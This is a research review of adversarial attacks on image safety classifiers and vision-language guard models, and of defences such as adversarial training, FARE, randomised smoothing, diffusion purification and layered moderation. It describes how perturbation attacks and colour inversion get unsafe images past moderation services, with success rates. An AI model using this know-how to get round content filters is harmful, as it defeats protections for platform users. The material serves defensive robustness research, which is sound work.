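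Comparing the four classifiers that use CLIP is fairer because their encoders are similar. The Stable Diffusion filter used no labelled images, MultiHeaded about 480, Q16 about 1,500 and the LAION detector about 242,000. The LAION detector had about 500 times as many labelled images as MultiHeaded but was easier to fool with FGSM, and it did no better on real images than the Stable Diffusion filter. The classifiers detect different kinds of content, which could hide a modest benefit from more labels, but a large benefit is unlikely.

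Narrow training data could explain the weakness only if the encoder's data were too narrow. That seems unlikely for CLIP, which has one of the broadest training sets of any encoder in these tests, yet PGD fooled all four CLIP-based classifiers almost every time.

CLIP is just as weak in ordinary object recognition. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested the original CLIP on a range of datasets with a perturbation budget of 1/255, less than half of UnsafeBench's. Average robust accuracy was 17.38% under 10-step PGD and 1.74% under AutoAttack. Broad pre-training did not protect CLIP from strong attacks, though it may have made weak ones less successful.

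The best evidence that varied labelled images help is PerspectiveVision, which was further trained on real and generated images and scored far higher under attack than LLaVA. However, Qu and colleagues didn't train a second version on a narrower set of the same size, so the gain, if it is real, could come from having more labelled images of any kind.

### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

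Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the correct label but can be reversed by tiny perturbations. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns because they help it predict labels.

To make this precise, they call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

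$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but fragile.

A small example shows why more data would not help. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each image, shape and texture. Shape averages 1 for unsafe images and −1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages 0.005 for unsafe images and −0.005 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.0025. Shape alone gives the correct label 84% of the time, texture alone 98%, and the best combination of the two almost 99%.

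The best combination weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 800 for texture. An unsafe image then scores 1 + 4 = 5 on average. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.01, the average score falls by 0.01 from shape and 8 from texture, to about −3, and the classifier catches only 9% of unsafe images. A classifier that used only shape would still catch 84% under the same attack. Even with unlimited training data, ordinary training would still produce the fragile combination, because it is more accurate on unperturbed images.

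Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image as that class. A perturbed image of a dog might be labelled "cat", though people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%.

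In a stricter version of the experiment, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If every dog is labeled "cat", for instance, a network that learns from visible content will misclassify dogs in the test. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the perturbations. Fragile patterns therefore help classify new images and are not just accidents of a small sample.

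However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would hold for photographs from another source. They could be shortcuts that depend on the dataset, in which case more varied training data might remove some of them. CLIP's failure at 1/255 suggests that many fragile patterns remain in broad data, but it does not show whether they are the ones Ilyas and colleagues found.

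In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile patterns and trained on them with four methods, three of which use no labels. With the method that did worst, training on robust patterns gave 79% of the accuracy reached with natural images, but training on fragile patterns gave only 31%. They conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts for a particular way of training. If so, changing the training task might matter more than adding images for the same task.

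### Weaknesses that don't come from the data

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. One possible cause is linear behavior, which can make a classifier vulnerable whatever images it learned from. Untrained networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so the weakness doesn't require narrow training data.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a weakness specific to one network. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the output of the other four, it probably alters a pattern that all five networks learned. If it affects only the attacked network, the researchers call it a bug.

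Many successful attacks were bugs when the perturbation budget was very small, but most altered shared patterns when it was larger. The bugs were also easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images with perturbations designed not to transfer, the network gave the correct label again about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations kept their effect 95% of the time.

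Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues removed most fragile patterns from the training images and then trained a network normally. Ilyas and colleagues had reported good robust accuracy, but Crawford and colleagues measured only 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They found that the cleaned images still contained fragile patterns, which probably explains the low accuracy. Because even a deliberate attempt to remove these patterns achieved little, collecting more varied images is unlikely to do better.

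Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then can't all have independent directions, so a change to one also affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. PGD found perturbations close to those their theory predicted. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports supporting experiments with toy models and ResNet18, a common image network.

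If superposition is an important cause, more varied training data could even make a classifier easier to fool, because the network would have to fit more concepts into the same number of dimensions. Neither paper tested this on a safety classifier.

### Two kinds of brittleness

Narrow training data explain classifiers' mistakes on unfamiliar images fairly well, but they explain mistakes under worst-case perturbations poorly.

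Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image-recognition models on images altered with overlaid shapes, blur, artistic styles and other changes that needed no access to the model. The models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and the attack success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. Their formula gives a success rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. Part of this drop is due to model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in size went with a drop of 13.4 points.

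The choice of images mattered as well as their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data nearly matched it. In a separate experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks coped with new mask shapes but not with new colours, as we would expect if training helps with the kinds of variation it includes and narrow data explain the weakness.

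Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 models on unfamiliar images, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, and against adversarial attacks. Pre-training on more data clearly helped with unfamiliar images, but it made one family of networks more robust to attacks and another less robust. Training on adversarial examples made models harder to attack but usually less accurate on unfamiliar images. If both weaknesses came mainly from narrow data, a remedy for one should not so often make the other worse.

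More varied training data don't always help, even with unfamiliar images. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) kept the number of pre-training images at 300,000 and varied how many ImageNet classes they came from. After further training on another task, the models were equally robust to a change in image type. But all the pre-training images were from ImageNet, so the experiment varied the subjects much more than the sources or styles. Safety classifiers may benefit more from a wider range of styles than from more kinds of objects.

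### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out how much the variety of training images matters, researchers would have to change only that. UnsafeBench has enough images for a small experiment. Researchers could train the same decision layer on the same CLIP encoder three times, once with 4,000 real images, once with 4,000 generated images, and once with 2,000 of each. Each set would need the same share of unsafe images, because 36% of the real images in UnsafeBench are unsafe, compared with 44% of the generated ones. More than 1,000 images of each kind would remain for testing.

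This would show only whether the variety of labelled images matters. To test the effect of the encoder's training data, researchers would have to train whole networks of the same design on equally large image collections from one, several and many sources. A second series with the same sources but different numbers of images would separate the effect of variety from that of size. Researchers would need to train each network from several random starts to avoid mistaking chance differences between runs for an effect of the data.

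The attack should be strong, have full access to each network, and search for the smallest perturbation that changes each classification. All networks should have the same false-alarm rate and be tested on the same unsafe images, chosen from those that every network detects before the attack. A separate test on unperturbed images from new sources would measure brittleness to unfamiliar data.

If narrow data cause the worst-case weakness, the smallest successful perturbation should grow as the training sources become more varied. If fragile patterns or high dimension are the main cause, more varied training sources should improve accuracy on new sources but hardly change the smallest successful perturbation. An increase from 0.002 to 0.004 would support the narrow-data explanation but would offer no practical protection, because 0.004 is only about one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

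## What makes classifiers harder to fool

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that someone has perturbed to mislead it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\Delta x,\,y)\Big].$$

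The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. Each training step runs a new short PGD search, because the weights have changed since the last one, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With three PGD steps, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

For a linear score $s(x)$, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If $y$ is +1 for unsafe images and −1 for safe ones, the worst perturbation lowers $y\,s(x)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, and the loss becomes

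$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y\,s(x)+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\Big).$$

Training therefore favours weights that separate the classes by more than $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, which was 1.5 in the earlier example with 150,528 equal weights.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In the example with shape and texture, it would make the classifier rely on shape, so accuracy on unaltered images would fall from almost 99% to 84%. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adds that the protection is typically specific to the kind of perturbation used in training.

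### Two ways to make CLIP robust

Most of the weakness of CLIP-based safety classifiers seems to lie in the encoder, so the encoder is the obvious part to retrain. Croce and colleagues compared two methods, TeCoA and FARE, which both fine-tune the image encoder of an ordinary CLIP model on adversarial examples.

TeCoA needs labelled images. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $f_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the sentence for class $k$, the loss for an image with label $y$ is

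$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\Delta x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\Delta x)}} .$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct class, so this is the usual classification loss under the worst perturbation.

FARE needs no labels. It keeps an unchanged copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to place each perturbed image where the original encoder placed the unperturbed one:

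$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert\Delta x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\Delta x)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

TeCoA trains the encoder only to tell its training classes apart, and ImageNet's classes are mostly everyday objects and animals. The encoder may therefore lose information about nudity or violence that a safety classifier needs. FARE trains the encoder to preserve the whole encoding, so a decision layer trained on ordinary CLIP should also work with the FARE version of the same encoder.

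Croce and colleagues trained encoders with both methods on ImageNet, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. The training made the encoders less accurate at recognising objects but better at predicting which of two images people find more similar to a third. One CLIP encoder's accuracy on this similarity test rose from 87.2% to 90.6% with FARE and to 92.3% with TeCoA. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fragile patterns that mean nothing to people, in which case making an encoder more robust does not always reduce its accuracy.

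### Detecting unsafe images with a robust encoder

To test the encoders on unsafe content, Croce and colleagues used them in their detector, which gives each image the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. For this test, the collection had 1,500 images: a third neutral, a third pornographic, and a third merely suggestive, which serve as a buffer for uncertain cases.

The table shows the results for attacks of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training. DreamSim, R-LPIPS and LipSim are existing models of visual similarity, and the last two were built to resist attacks.

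| Encoder | Unsafe images labelled unsafe, before → under attack | Safe images labelled safe, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% → 4.2% | 89.4% → 1.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% → 5.4% | 88.6% → 0.8% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% → 35.2% | 40.2% → 7.0% |
| LipSim, better of two versions | 65.8% → 26.2% | 69.2% → 35.0% |
| CLIP after TeCoA | 79.0% → 70.4% | 74.2% → 46.6% |
| CLIP after FARE | 92.2% → 75.0% | 88.6% → 50.6% |

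FARE detected more than 90% of unsafe images without an attack and 75% under attack, whereas no existing model stayed above 40%. Much of the gain came from adversarial training in general, since TeCoA reached 70%. But TeCoA was unreliable. With a different CLIP encoder, it recognised only 32.2% of unsafe images before any attack, while FARE recognised 94.8% before the attack and 74.4% under it. We would expect this if TeCoA discards information that ImageNet's labels don't require.

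This test again used the encoder-only attack, so the attacker did not have the 1,500 labelled images and aimed for 16 others from the opposite class. An attacker who knew the labelled collection could aim for the nearest safe image in it, which might be much closer. The attack also wasn't always as strong as possible. On the weak TeCoA encoder, it raised the share of unsafe images recognised from 32.2% to 36.8%. A worst-case attack could not raise that share, because it could leave an image unchanged.

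Croce and colleagues checked their search on the similarity test. Raising the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 left the FARE encoder's robust accuracy at 74.3%, and a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image didn't lower it either. These checks make it less likely that the search got stuck, but they don't show what a better-informed attacker could do to the detector, so the 75% is best read as an upper limit.

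### Two detectors together

Croce and colleagues also combined the FARE detector with LAION's, blocking an image if either flagged it. For this test they removed the buffer class.

| Detector | Safe images wrongly flagged, no attack | Unsafe images caught, before → under attack | Safe images passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 1.8% | 99.6% → 28.2% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 7.8% | 98.4% → 82.8% | 56.4% |
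| Either one | 10.4% | 99.8% → 91.0% | 9.3% |

They attacked each detector separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one detector resisted its own attack. A real attacker would need one altered image that fools both detectors, which is harder. If the attacks were perfect, 91.0% would therefore be a lower limit.

But these attacks used only the encoders. An attacker with access to the whole LAION detector can get every unsafe image past it. The pair is then guaranteed to catch only what the FARE detector catches on its own, which is at most 82.8%, and less if the attacker also knows the labelled collection.

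The drawback is that the share of safe images wrongly flagged rises from 1.8% to 10.4%. Croce and colleagues consider this acceptable for a training set, because a missed unsafe image can do serious harm, while a safe image removed by mistake can be replaced. It would be much harder to accept on a platform. Part of the gain may come from stricter blocking, so a fairer comparison would lower LAION's threshold until it also flagged 10.4% of safe images.

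The combination also makes deliberate false alarms easier, because an attacker can get a safe image blocked by fooling either detector. Only 9.3% of safe images were still classified as safe under this attack.

### Robust encoders in vision-language classifiers

A robust encoder can also replace the ordinary one in a vision-language model. Malik and colleagues made this swap in LLaVA and attacked the resulting model with their strongest method at a perturbation size of 8/255. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures.

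| Version of LLaVA | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with adversarial training on web-scale images and captions | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, plus adversarial training of the language model | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The large-scale encoder did best and lost little ordinary accuracy, which suggests that adversarial training benefits from much more data than ImageNet contains. LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 25.9% under a weaker attack but 14.2% under a stronger one. The FARE detector for unsafe images was tested against only a single search, so its 75% might also fall under a stronger attack.

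Adversarially training the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy without an attack from 54.5% to 36.5% and left its accuracy under attack at zero. The language model probably can't learn to correct an encoding that no longer describes the picture.

Fox and colleagues report that Meta recommends adversarial training before deploying the guard model Llama Guard 3 Vision, and they find this odd for a model meant to be a ready-made security component. If Malik and colleagues' result also holds for safety verdicts, which they did not test, developers who follow Meta's advice would have to start with the encoder.

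### Randomised smoothing

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) describes the method as adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the majority result.

Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies receive the verdict "unsafe", where $p$ is above one half. With two classes, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

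$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority verdict. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because a normally distributed number is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance $d$ from the image, a noisy copy stays on the original side with probability $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$, so $d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The majority changes only after the image has moved a distance $d$. A flat boundary is the worst case, so with a curved boundary and the same $p$, changing the majority takes a shift at least as large.

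With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. UnsafeBench allows each of the image's 150,528 values to change by up to 0.01. Changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation of length $0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3.9$, nearly seven times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate does cover a change of 0.0015 to every value, which is less than half a step on the 0–255 scale, or a change of one full step to about 22,000 of the values.

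Stronger noise doesn't solve this. A radius of 3.9 at $p$ = 0.99 would require σ = 1.7, which would make the picture unrecognisable because the whole range from black to white is only 1. Even σ = 0.25 typically changes pixel values by about 64 steps. NudeNet's confidence in unsafe images had already fallen to 0.25 at σ = 0.15, so a smoothed version might often certify them as "safe". The certificate guarantees only that a verdict is stable, so the verdict can still be wrong. A classifier would need training on noisy images before it is smoothed.

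Smoothing is also slow, because the classifier can only estimate $p$ from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, it has to give about 690 noisy copies the same label, with no exceptions. At 0.3 seconds per copy, a vision-language classifier would take almost three and a half minutes.

Xu, Luo and Liu apply a similar idea to the text. Their method rephrases the user's question several times, splits each version into simpler questions and combines the answers. It works with closed models but gives no certificate. They report consistent gains, but the attacker they describe optimises the perturbation for the original question. Rephrasing may help less against damage in the encoder, because that damage doesn't depend on the question. Malik and colleagues found that other changes to the wording, such as a warning that the image might be manipulated, helped only marginally against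 a strong attack unless the encoder was robust.

### Training on noise, blur and colour changes

Developers often train classifiers on copies of their images with added noise, blur or different colours. This takes less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require searching for perturbations that fool the classifier. But it probably gives little protection against optimised perturbations.

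Training on random changes mainly teaches a classifier to withstand changes in typical directions, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. A linear classifier illustrates this for noise. Suppose that training on noise with σ = 0.25 has taught it to label 99% of noisy copies of an image correctly. The boundary is then 0.58 away from the image, as in the calculation above. With equal weights, an optimised change of 0.0015 to each value is enough to reach it.

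Blurring every image before classification gave no protection against Carlini and Wagner's adapted attack, which is only indirect evidence that learning to ignore fine detail may not help much either. Changing the colours of training images should teach a classifier to rely less on colour, but an attacker can still perturb the patterns of light and dark.

Such training should be more useful against the same visible changes in uploads. But it has to include the transformations people use, because the benefit may not extend to others, as Zimmerli and colleagues found with new mask colours.

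A simpler remedy for colour inversion is for the service to invert every upload and classify both versions. Inverting an inverted picture restores the original, apart from small compression losses, so the second check should catch nearly all the pictures that got past Amazon's service this way. Checking both versions would double the computation and could add false alarms, and it would not help if the attacker also added noise.

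### Cleaning the image first

Another approach is to remove the perturbation before classification. In 2023, Bethany and colleagues introduced UGuard, which does this for unsafe images showing sexual content, cyberbullying or self-harm. It separates the coarse structure of an image from its fine detail, where they expected most of the perturbation to be. It then rebuilds the fine detail from patterns learned from clean images and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier.

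Under AutoAttack, the strongest attack Bethany and colleagues tested, UGuard classified 84% to 91% of the images correctly, depending on the category, compared with 0% to 5% for an ordinary network. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the adversarial training. They also left attacks on the cleaning step to future work, so the result doesn't show how well UGuard would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

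Newer methods clean images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure, from 2022, adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to restore the picture. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but too much destroys details the classifier needs.

DiffPure's reported robustness has depended heavily on the attack used to test it. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Wesego and Rooshenas report all the figures except the second, which comes from the original DiffPure paper, as quoted in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

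| Attack on DiffPure | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients, averaged over random noise | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack, as the original paper ran it | 70.6% |
| PGD, averaged over random noise | 51.3% |
| DiffBreak | 0% |

DiffBreak, from 2025, makes smooth changes that resemble natural variation in images, so the diffusion model tends to leave them in. It limits how different the picture looks instead of how far each pixel value moves. That limit isn't the same as in the other tests, but a defence that fails on every image still gives no protection against this attacker. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran DiffBreak on a newer version of DiffPure.

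Two studies help explain the earlier high scores. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that diffusion cleaning works mainly because its randomness hides the best attack direction, and that it is poor at removing the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that cleaning rarely restores the original image. It also examined a shortcut in which the attacker calculates gradients as if the cleaning step did nothing. The shortcut works well against blur and JPEG compression, which barely change the image, but much less well against diffusion models. A test that uses only this shortcut therefore overstates how robust diffusion cleaning is.

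TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, repeatedly adjusts an image towards a diffusion model's restorations of it at two or three noise levels. The high levels suppress the perturbation, and the low ones preserve detail. A version with two levels kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with simplified gradients, but only 71.1% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole cleaning process. Another version, which adds a model of perturbations trained on adversarial examples, kept 87.5% under the same AutoAttack test and 90.1% under DiffBreak.

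These are the best results for image cleaning here, but they come from the developers' own tests. The strict attack covered 128 images, so chance alone could move the 87.5% by about six points either way. An older defence in the same comparison scored 74.2% under the strict attack and 65.0% under the supposedly weaker PGD. The images may have differed, but the strict attack may also have worked less well than it should. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, while the usual input of a safety classifier has 49 times as many. TARO also slows down every classification.

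### Quick fixes for CLIP

Retraining an encoder takes a lot of compute, so many recent papers propose ways to protect CLIP while it is in use. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, distinguishes methods that adapt the model to each incoming image from those that leave its weights unchanged. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight of these defences. Without a defence, CLIP classified 0.6% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, and the defences raised this to between 10% and 61%. The defence that scored highest on ImageNet reached only 29% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

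The size of such gains often depends on what the attacker knows. *FPT-Noise* (2025) improved CLIP's average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack by 52 percentage points, but the perturbation budget was only 1/255 and the attacker did not know about the defence. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that existing defences of this type remain vulnerable to attacks designed to bypass them.

Malik and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing what happens to an image before the model sees it. They added random noise to each image before passing it to LLaVA, which raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. Most of the gain remained when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many random draws. The defence failed against fully adaptive attackers with complete access, so Malik and colleagues recommend noise only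 against attackers who don't know what happens to their images.

Scoring errors have also inflated some results. Some tests include images that CLIP misclassified even before the attack. If the defence happens to move such an image into the correct class, the test counts this as a recovery. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found this error in the published results of two earlier defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP. The error can make a defended model look more accurate under attack than the original model was without an attack.

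### Several layers of moderation

Since no classifier is reliable on its own, *Old Tricks, New Models* recommends a layered system that combines several signals, sends uncertain or high-risk images for further review, and is regularly tested for robustness. The audit did not test any of these measures, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

The evidence is strongest for using **several different checks**. It includes the combination of LAION's detector with a robust one, and Yuan and colleagues' test on distorted advertisements, 64.4% of which triggered at least one of the four detectors, far more than the best one caught alone. But false alarms also add up. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 2% of safe images, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag 7.8%.

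Combining checks helps most when they fail on different images, but two classifiers with the same encoder may fail on the same ones. A different kind of check compares uploads with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known illegal images. Croce and colleagues note that LAION used such hashes as well as its detector when it revised LAION-5B. Hashes can only find material that someone has already catalogued.

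**Limits on repeated queries** mainly slow down attackers who search by trial and error. The black-box attack that Croce and colleagues used made 5,000 queries per image, so a limit of a few hundred a day would make it very slow. But perturbations prepared on another model and simple changes such as inverting colours don't need such a search. At the audit's 8.1% success rate, someone who posts ten different inverted pornographic images would have about a 57% chance of getting at least one past OpenAI's service. Suspending accounts after the first flagged upload would help more here, but it would also punish users for the classifier's mistakes. Attackers can get around both measures by opening more accounts.

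**Human review of uncertain cases** works best for ordinary errors and weak attacks. In the earlier example, a perturbation with ε = 0.01 lowered the probability of "unsafe" from 77% to 42%, so a reviewer who checks every image between 30% and 70% would still see it. With ε = 0.02, the probability falls to 14% and the image passes without review. Because a strong attack produces high-confidence errors, a platform would also need to review a random sample of the images that the classifier scores as clearly safe.

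Human review takes a lot of time. If a classifier is uncertain about 2% of a million daily uploads and each takes ten seconds to review, reviewers need about 56 hours a day. Attackers can add to this workload by making guard models flag safe inputs as unsafe, a type of attack that *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies.

Reviewers also have to look at disturbing pictures. UGuard is meant to reduce this burden by blacking out only the parts of an image that its classifier labels unsafe. Bethany and colleagues tested it on 1,020 explicit and self-harm images from the internet and judged that it had made 91.5% of them safe to view. They did not measure whether it made the work less distressing. An image that fools the classifier would still reach reviewers uncovered.

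**Regular robustness tests** can require few resources. Sending 1,000 images to a service in their original form and with three fixed colour changes takes 4,000 queries, which was enough to show how badly Amazon's service handles inverted colours. A company can also run white-box attacks on its own classifier, which outsiders can't, and repeat them whenever it updates the model. These attacks take more computing time and need staff who can tell whether an attack failed because the classifier is robust or because the attack was weak.

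Researchers are also limited in which images they can test on. Croce and colleagues used a small labelled collection because storing many explicit images on their servers was a problem. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers cannot access child sexual abuse material at all, so they have to estimate a detector's robustness on it from tests with legal pornography.
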